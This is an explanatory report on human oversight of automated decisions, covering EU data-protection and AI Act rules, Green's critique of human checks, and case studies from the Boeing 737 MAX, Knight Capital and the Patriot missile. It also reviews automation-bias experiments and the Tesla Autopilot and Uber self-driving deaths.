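The European Union has two main rules on human involvement in automated decisions, and governments have begun work on a third set of rules, for weapons. They differ in whether a person has to make the decision or only be able to oversee it:

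| Rule | What it requires of people | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, General Data Protection Regulation | A human decision, unless an exception applies | In force |
| Article 14, AI Act: high-risk systems generally | Oversight only | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 14(5), AI Act: identifying people remotely by face or other biometric data | Confirmation by two people, with exceptions | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
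| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | Governments have agreed to develop rules within two years |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. European guidance, which Green quotes, says that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk relay the score.

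These rules may change. In May 2026 the European Parliament was working on a separate proposal to amend data protection law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

Article 14 governs how companies design a system, not who makes each decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains. An employer could comply with Article 14 and still let the system reject job applicants without a person reading each application, although Article 22 might then forbid it.

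The stricter biometric rule bars anyone from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, systems already in use by the new dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

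UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the outcome contained no firm commitment, which is fair, since the agreement does not yet require a human decision or even human oversight.

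### When a human check protects a bad system

Green argues that laws like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 stressed that officials should be free to use their own judgment, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found two faults in all three approaches.

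People are bad at checking a computer's decisions. Police in London who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system believed them about three times as often as they were correct. When judges overrule algorithms, they often make the decision worse, as the bail studies also found. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes a bad system look acceptable. If officials expect to overrule an algorithm often because they distrust it, they should improve it or stop using it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this choice in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court let judges consult the score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the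 score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

Having a person check the computer's output also shifts blame onto whoever does the checking. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's suppliers and the police chief all blamed the investigators, who had not chosen to buy the system. The chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

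Green accepts that people may get better at oversight. He suggests asking them for their own judgment before they see the computer's, much as the Swedish radiologists looked at each image before switching on the AI's marks. He also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he doubts that training can remove the problem, since it reduces overreliance without eliminating it.

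A better reply is that human decisions serve purposes besides accuracy. An official who predicts no better than the algorithm can still notice that it has mixed up two people with the same name, or listen to someone explain why they missed an appointment. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions and matches, so it is less relevant to correcting a plain mistake of fact or hearing an appeal. His argument succeeds against oversight as a general method of quality control, but not against reserving decisions for people when the goals are disputed or someone has to answer for the decision.

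Green adds that even perfect oversight would make an unjust system harder to oppose. That is true, but a more accurate algorithm would do the same, and few people would consider that a reason to keep an algorithm inaccurate. A government should decide separately, and first, whether to use facial recognition at all.

He wants to keep human oversight but require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. They would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee it, testing first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results, including who gets overruled and why. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

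Robodebt supports this proposal but also shows its weak point. A published trial on people with irregular earnings would have exposed the false debts quickly. The scheme had political approval, but the royal commission found that the proposal put to cabinet was misleading because it did not say that averaging would need a change in the law. Elected bodies can be poor overseers if nobody gives them the facts, so the published evidence probably matters more than the vote.

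### What a real decision-maker needs

A person who is supposed to make a decision, or to review one, needs information, time, competence and authority. Before relying on an officer to approve welfare debts, for example, an agency should be able to answer yes to these questions:

1. Can the officer see the payslips and declared earnings behind the debt, and ask the recipient for facts that the computer lacks?
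2. Does the officer have enough time to study them before the demand goes out?
3. Does the officer know the law, how the computer calculates debts and where it tends to go wrong, and later find out which decisions were mistaken?
4. Can the officer cancel the debt without risking a penalty for doing so, and get the whole scheme halted if the same error keeps appearing?

Time is the easiest of these to check. An officer who has to approve 200 debts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. If checking the payslips takes 20 minutes, the officer can review 22 debts properly and has to sign the other 178 without checking them. The same calculation applies to someone approving an AI agent's requests. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review, so the agency has to do this calculation itself, and then hire more officers or send out fewer demands.

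## When a computer is given too much authority

An officer who lacks the information, time or power to stop a false debt is not really in charge of it. The same can be true of pilots, traders and soldiers, whose computers can do irreversible harm within minutes. Five design faults lead to this kind of excessive automation:

1. The computer acts on a single input that nothing checks.
2. Its action is too strong for people to counter, or repeats until they can't keep up.
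3. Its users don't know that the function exists or that it is acting.
4. They have no override that works in practice.
5. It operates in conditions in which nobody has tested it.

The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX had all five.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), this meant that at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the pilot could pull the nose up with less force than regulations require. This makes it easier to stall the aircraft by accident.

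Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a second motive for MCAS, which was to make the new aircraft handle so much like the old one that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

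In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move farther for the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. The rules allowed this because Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which permits a failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for the next class, "hazardous", is once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the sensors actually failed about once per million sensor hours, based on one failure in the roughly 500,000 hours the fleet had flown by the first crash, with two sensors on each aircraft. That rate is a tenth of the "major" limit but ten times the "hazardous" limit. One failure is weak evidence for a rate, but if the estimate is about right,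 the rules allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor only because of the "major" classification.

The classification in turn depended on assumptions about pilots. Following official guidance, Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds. It expected them to pull back on the control column, then trim the aircraft with switches on the control wheel, moving the stabiliser until they no longer had to pull. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so the full 2.5 degrees took just over nine seconds.

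Using the trim switches also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed a pilot would fully undo each activation. But a pilot who undid only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement would be half a degree further out of trim every time, and 5 degrees out after ten activations.

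Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without a false sensor reading. According to the US accident investigators' report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), the test pilots therefore never faced the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. KNKT adds that the simulated movements stopped at 0.6 degrees and that Boeing did not simulate repeated activations.

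Airline pilots knew even less about MCAS, which the manual did not describe, as Shneiderman notes. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. If MCAS failed, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser (one that keeps moving without their command) and follow a procedure they had memorised on the older 737. The main step is to flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Pilots' training for the new aircraft did not cover this procedure again.

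### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar for Jakarta with a replacement left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from just after take-off until landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain's speed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving.

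The crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, far longer than the three seconds Boeing had assumed. The captain then turned off the motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the nose-down movements returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. His reports afterwards did not mention the stick shaker or the switches.

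The next morning the aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back within two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain kept countering it while the first officer searched for the right checklist. The captain then handed over control without explaining that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the pull needed to hold the nose up grew to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

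Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling crews to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure for this kind of failure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew moved the switches to cutout.

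That stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the pilots' electric trim while the aircraft was still badly out of trim. They had to keep pulling on the column, and trimming by hand did not work. The flight recorder shows two short bursts of electric trim about half a minute before the crash, suggesting that the pilots had turned the motor back on. Five seconds after those bursts, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

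Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation think the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design. The Indonesian findings, summarised in AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), attribute the first crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance.

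The design was at fault, even though a better-prepared crew might have saved either aircraft. Three crews faced the same failure, and only the one with an extra pilot in the cockpit survived. The Ethiopian crew crashed despite having the new instructions and finding the right switches. The override worked on only one of the three flights, so it can't be the main protection against a fault that can destroy the aircraft.

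### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA cleared it to return to service on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed the design in ways that correspond closely to the five faults:

| Fault | Original design | Design approved in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | One sensor | Two sensors; MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
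| Strong or repeated action | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time, again and again | One activation each time the angle becomes high, and a limit that leaves the pilot able to control the nose with the column |
| Hidden function | No description in the manual; the alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | Training on MCAS; the alert works on every aircraft |
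| Override that fails in practice | Safety depended on a prompt and complete response | Safety does not depend on a prompt response; eight new or revised procedures |
| Untested conditions | No simulation of a false reading with all its alarms | Tests of false readings, and simulator trials with airline crews |

The 5.5-degree check would have caught both bad sensors, which were wrong by about 21 and 59 degrees. It would not catch two sensors that had frozen at the same false angle, because they would agree. The limits on strength and repetition protect the aircraft even if the check fails.

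The review of MCAS also found a separate, very unlikely fault in the flight-control computers that could move the stabiliser and require the pilots to act quickly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers and shuts down false commands. The FAA concluded that no remaining failure of this system requires immediate action or exceptional skill from the pilots.

### A trading program with no automatic stop

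The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in one morning because its trading program had no automatic stop and its staff had no plan for stopping it. This happened even though the staff knew about the program, could see what it was doing and were allowed to turn it off.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error back nine years. The program received customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. Knight stopped using the program's Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but did not test whether the function still worked. In July 2012 they installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. A technician forgot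 to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server activated Power Peg. Because the program had no working counter, it kept sending orders for purchases and sales it had already completed. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

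Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. The account that held them had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, so anyone watching had to know the limit already.

The staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They might have found the real cause before the market opened, because an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that morning containing the words "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

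Knight had already received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly 7.5 million dollars because one of its trading desks used leftover test data in the live market. It fixed that system without asking whether its other programs could also send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the SEC's charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement of a 2010 rule on controlling access to the markets.

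### A missile that nobody can call back

A missile strike can't be undone, unlike a purchase of unwanted shares, which a trader can reverse by selling at a loss. Shneiderman cites the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War in 2003, as a disaster caused by excessive autonomy. Yet he also groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers, as devices that may act without waiting for a person if their makers have tested them thoroughly.

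A weapon of this kind is hard to test because the mix of targets in a war may be very different from the mix on a test range. In a hypothetical example, a missile battery recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. A test with 50 missiles and 50 friendly aircraft would have a 95 per cent chance of showing no mistakes. In a war, 10,000 friendly flights might pass the battery for every ten enemy missiles. The battery would then identify about 20 targets as missiles, and about half of them would be friendly aircraft.

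The computer's decision to fire is far less trustworthy in the war than it was in the test, even though the computer has not changed. As with other overrides, an operator with a few seconds to veto the launch could help only with evidence the computer lacked, such as a radio call or a flight plan.

### Matching limits to faults

These cases suggest five remedies, most of which engineers knew long before the 737 MAX. A 2003 American design standard, the FAA's *Automation*, called for ways to check a system's inputs, clear feedback on its actions, a manual override, and tests with representative users under failure conditions.

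The first remedy is independent inputs. If two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the computer can't tell which sensor is at fault. That is enough for MCAS, which can simply stop. A function that has to continue needs a third source, so that the computer can use the reading on which two sources agree. The second input can also come from something other than a sensor. Knight's program could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would soon have shown that it was trading far more shares than customers had asked for.

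Bounded authority means limiting how much the computer can do before a person has time to react. A designer can estimate the limit from

harm before a person stops the computer = harm per second × seconds needed to stop it

Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average. At that rate, if its staff needed ten minutes to find and disconnect the right program, they would lose about $100 million even if they did everything correctly. The program would have had to stop itself within six seconds to keep the loss below $1 million. The designer should assume a realistic response time, such as the 3 minutes and 40 seconds that the first Lion Air crew needed, rather than the three seconds in the guidance.

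People also need to see what the computer is doing, but more alarms may not help. The pilots of the 737 MAX had a shaking column and several warnings about speed and altitude, but none of these showed that MCAS was moving the stabiliser. Knight's staff received 97 emails. The NTSB recommended developing standards for tools that diagnose a failure and show the crew which action is most urgent. A single message that the sensors disagreed and that MCAS was moving the stabiliser would have been more useful to the 737 MAX pilots than all the other warnings.

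Testers should try an override under a realistic workload, starting with the broken part and letting every alarm sound. They should also check whether people can undo what the computer has already done. The cutout switches on the Ethiopian flight did not allow this, because they disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to reverse the computer's changes.

Even a good test can't prove that people are extremely reliable. If 300 crews in a row used an override successfully, the designer could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one crew in 100 would fail. Few manufacturers would test that many crews, and a failure rate of one in 100 is still high for a fault that can destroy an airliner. Where a mistake would be catastrophic, the designer therefore has to limit the computer's authority as well as provide an override.

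The last remedy is a safe state, in which the computer can stop without causing new harm. MCAS has one because the aircraft can fly without it, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out. A trading program has one too, since disconnecting it from the market delays customers but stops the losses. Knight's staff needed an instruction to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. A missile battery has no safe state, because holding fire is deadly if a missile really is incoming. Its designers have to improve how it identifies targets or restrict automatic firing to places and times where friendly aircraft do not fly.

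### When an override does more harm than good

An override also lets people cancel a correct action. Operators at Three Mile Island did this when they turned down the emergency cooling. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm made worse predictions than it did. Adding an override to every automatic function will therefore make some of them more dangerous.

Whether an override helps depends on two quantities:

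harm prevented = wrong actions × share of them that people cancel × harm of a wrong action

harm caused = right actions × share of them that people cancel × harm of losing a right action

Suppose a computer takes 1,000 actions, ten of them wrong. People who can override it cancel half of the wrong actions and 2 per cent of the right ones, so they prevent five mistakes and cause about 20. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the override makes the system worse. If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as cancelling a right one, the override prevents 50 units of harm and causes 20, so the designer should include it.

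The case for letting people override a computer is strongest when they have time to do so, when they have evidence that the computer lacks, and when a wrong action does much more harm than a missing one. The original MCAS easily met the last condition. Cancelling a correct activation would have left the pilot with a lighter control column near a stall, while failing to cancel a wrong one destroyed two aircraft. The same reasoning applies to a trading program, where an unnecessary halt costs far less than 45 minutes of unwanted trades.

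Emergency cooling in a reactor is the opposite case. Starting it when it isn't needed costs money, but cancelling it when the core needs cooling can cause a meltdown. This supports the nuclear regulators' ban on cancelling a safety system that is responding correctly.

The 2003 FAA standard allows a computer to veto a user's action without an override only when the user has too little time to decide. This is a good rule for cockpits and control desks, but it is too narrow for the reactor. The operators may have half an hour, which is plenty of time to decide, and still be more likely than the safety system to make the wrong decision.

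A designer who is unsure whether to include an override can often reduce the risks of either choice. Requiring a second person to confirm a cancellation should stop people from cancelling as many correct actions, but it adds a delay. The system could also make cancelling easy when its sensors disagree and hard when they all show the same danger. Limiting the strength of the automatic action reduces the harm when it is wrong, so less depends on the override. The revised MCAS is limited in this way, so a pilot who has never heard of the cutout switches can still hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

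## When people stop checking the computer

Limits and overrides that depend on people work only if someone notices that the computer has gone wrong. Many designers give that job to a supervisor, who watches the computer and has to step in if it fails. This arrangement, called supervised automation, often leads to overreliance, even though it seems to combine the computer's speed with human judgment. Overreliance means depending on a computer more than its accuracy in the situation warrants.

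### Why checking stops

Even careful people become overreliant, because checking a reliable computer rarely turns anything up. Suppose a pharmacist checks the doses that a program calculates, the program makes one mistake in 1,000, and each check takes 30 seconds. At 50 prescriptions a day, the pharmacist will find one mistake every 20 working days on average, after 8 hours and 20 minutes of checking. Answering the phone or talking to a patient gets results at once, so the pharmacist's attention shifts to those tasks. Nothing bad happens for weeks, which makes the skipped checks look unnecessary, and the pharmacist is thinking about something else when the program makes a dangerous mistake.

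Checking less is sometimes sensible. Few people, for example, need to verify every correction a spelling program makes. It becomes overreliance when the harm from missed mistakes outweighs the effort saved by not checking. The pharmacist can't easily tell when that has happened, because a missed mistake goes unnoticed until someone is hurt.

Fewer checks can also cancel most of the benefit of a better computer:

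undetected mistakes = computer's error rate × (1 − share of mistakes that people catch)

If a program is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and an alert person catches 90 per cent of its mistakes, one case in 1,000 goes wrong. Suppose a new version is wrong in only 0.1 per cent of cases, but the person now catches just 10 per cent of its mistakes. Then 0.9 cases in 1,000 go wrong, only 10 per cent fewer than before, even though the program makes 90 per cent fewer mistakes.

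Researchers distinguish three problems that often occur together. Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely to notice its failures, as when a nurse looking after pain pumps stops reading the dose totals. Automation bias means relying on a computer's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of other available evidence. The nurse might raise a dose because the pump recommends it, although the patient is hard to wake, or might assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded. The third problem is losing awareness of the system's state, as when the nurse answers an alarm without knowing how much morphine the patient has had. This can happen just because the nurse started a shift without a proper handover.

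### The classic experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

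After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when watching the system was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So they could monitor it but stopped when they had other work competing for their attention, as most real supervisors do.

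The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier, then tested whether people miss things because of the automation or would have missed them anyway. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes a simulated flight in which 80 students responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

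They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which the aid was silent, while those without an aid missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the aided group still did better overall:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
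| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 difficult events, where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes were equally harmful, but not if a mistake on a difficult event did more than 1.8 times as much harm as one on an ordinary event. That could easily be true outside the laboratory, where the events a computer fails to recognise tend to be unusual.

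The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 81 per cent of the time, when the actual figure was about 94 per cent. Thinking too highly of the aid therefore doesn't explain why they followed it, and telling people that a computer is fallible is unlikely to be enough.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) investigated why people accept wrong diagnoses from automated aids. In earlier studies by Manzey's group, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants had accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that helped them run a simulated life-support system. Most of those people had not fully checked the diagnosis against the available readings. In the 2012 experiments, some people looked at the contradictory readings but discounted them, and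 others looked without taking them in.

False memories can later hide a failure to check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that they tended to "remember" seeing signs that were not there but that they would have expected. An investigator therefore can't establish that a supervisor checked something by asking them, or even by confirming that the right screen was open.

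### Advice from current AI

Radiologists reading mammograms show the same effect, and experience protects them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

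| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Even so, the drop is too large for hard cases alone to explain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that had a similar result. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what it was without AI.

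The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that earlier research is mixed on whether time pressure has the same effect.

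*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its accuracy. Their training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Everyone also had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a way to reduce overreliance.

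In real clinics the effect may be weaker, or harder to see. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The researchers could do little better than chance at telling these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, which is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant any serious mistakes, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

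Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that nobody yet knows how far the older findings apply to chatbots. The older experiments gave trained people one well-defined job, whereas nearly a billion people use generative AI for all kinds of tasks without training, so the effects could be stronger or weaker. A chatbot's mistakes are often plausible, which makes them harder to notice than a gauge reading in the red.

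### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people pay less attention as a computer does more, each increase in automation should have a drawback. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Several of them tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if the computer takes over later stages of a task or leaves the person less to do within a stage.

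More automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but also with worse performance after the automation failed (−0.34) and poorer awareness of the system's state (−0.29). These harms seemed to increase most sharply when the computer went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In experiments that covered this change, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments, both by the same Berlin group.

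In an experiment on aircraft icing that Manzey and colleagues describe, one aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the computer. The aid that recommended an action hurt their performance more, perhaps because pilots could accept its recommendation without thinking about the ice, which they had to do when choosing the action themselves.

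Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that designers can rely on this pattern. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. They also reject ranking complex equipment by level of automation. Several airlines wrote policies based on such levels and then abandoned them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single ranking.

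*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness rose with automation, and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, for several reasons:

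- The failure was a valve that would not close, while the computer support kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect.

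The point about the valve is the most damaging. A display that correctly guides operators through a procedure should help them deal with a broken valve, but we can learn little from that about what they would do if the display were wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about the evidence still holds, though, because few experiments have tested professionals and the results conflict. When the aid was wrong, pilots in the icing experiment did worse with the more automated version, but the nuclear crews handled failures no worse as automation increased. Designers therefore can't assume that experts are immune, or that figures from students apply to a reactor crew.

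The degree of automation is only part of the explanation, because people can also stop checking a backup display. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used a simulated air traffic control task with two aids, a simple one that highlighted aircraft that might conflict and a more automated one. The highlighting could help participants when the more automated aid failed, but if both failed, participants were worse at noticing, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

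### Two deaths on the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway hit a lorry that was turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither he nor the car braked. The car's Autopilot was controlling the steering and speed, and the driver was supposed to keep his hands on the wheel, watch the road and take over whenever necessary. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

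The driver had enough time to stop. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, concluded that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 119 km/h the car covered about 230 metres in that time. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as in the earlier examples needs about 128 metres to stop from that speed, so he could have looked away for the first three seconds and still avoided the crash. The time test assumes that the person is watching when the danger appears, and here the automation made that less likely.

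The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying so heavily on Autopilot that he stopped paying attention. It also blamed Tesla's design, which let him stay inattentive for long periods and use Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, although Tesla's guidance advised against using it on such roads.

The second death happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and brake if the software failed. These were the last seconds, according to the NTSB:

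| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detected Herzberg, about 110 metres ahead |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an imminent collision but began a one-second delay |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The warning sounded |
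| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. An attentive driver could stop from that speed in about 56 metres, but the operator had been looking at a mobile phone and braked only after the impact.

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and it had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It relied on the operator to step in instead. But when the software recognised the danger, only 1.2 seconds remained, and a driver typically needs 1.5 seconds to react. The operator could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg without the software's help, after many hours in which watching the road had made no difference.

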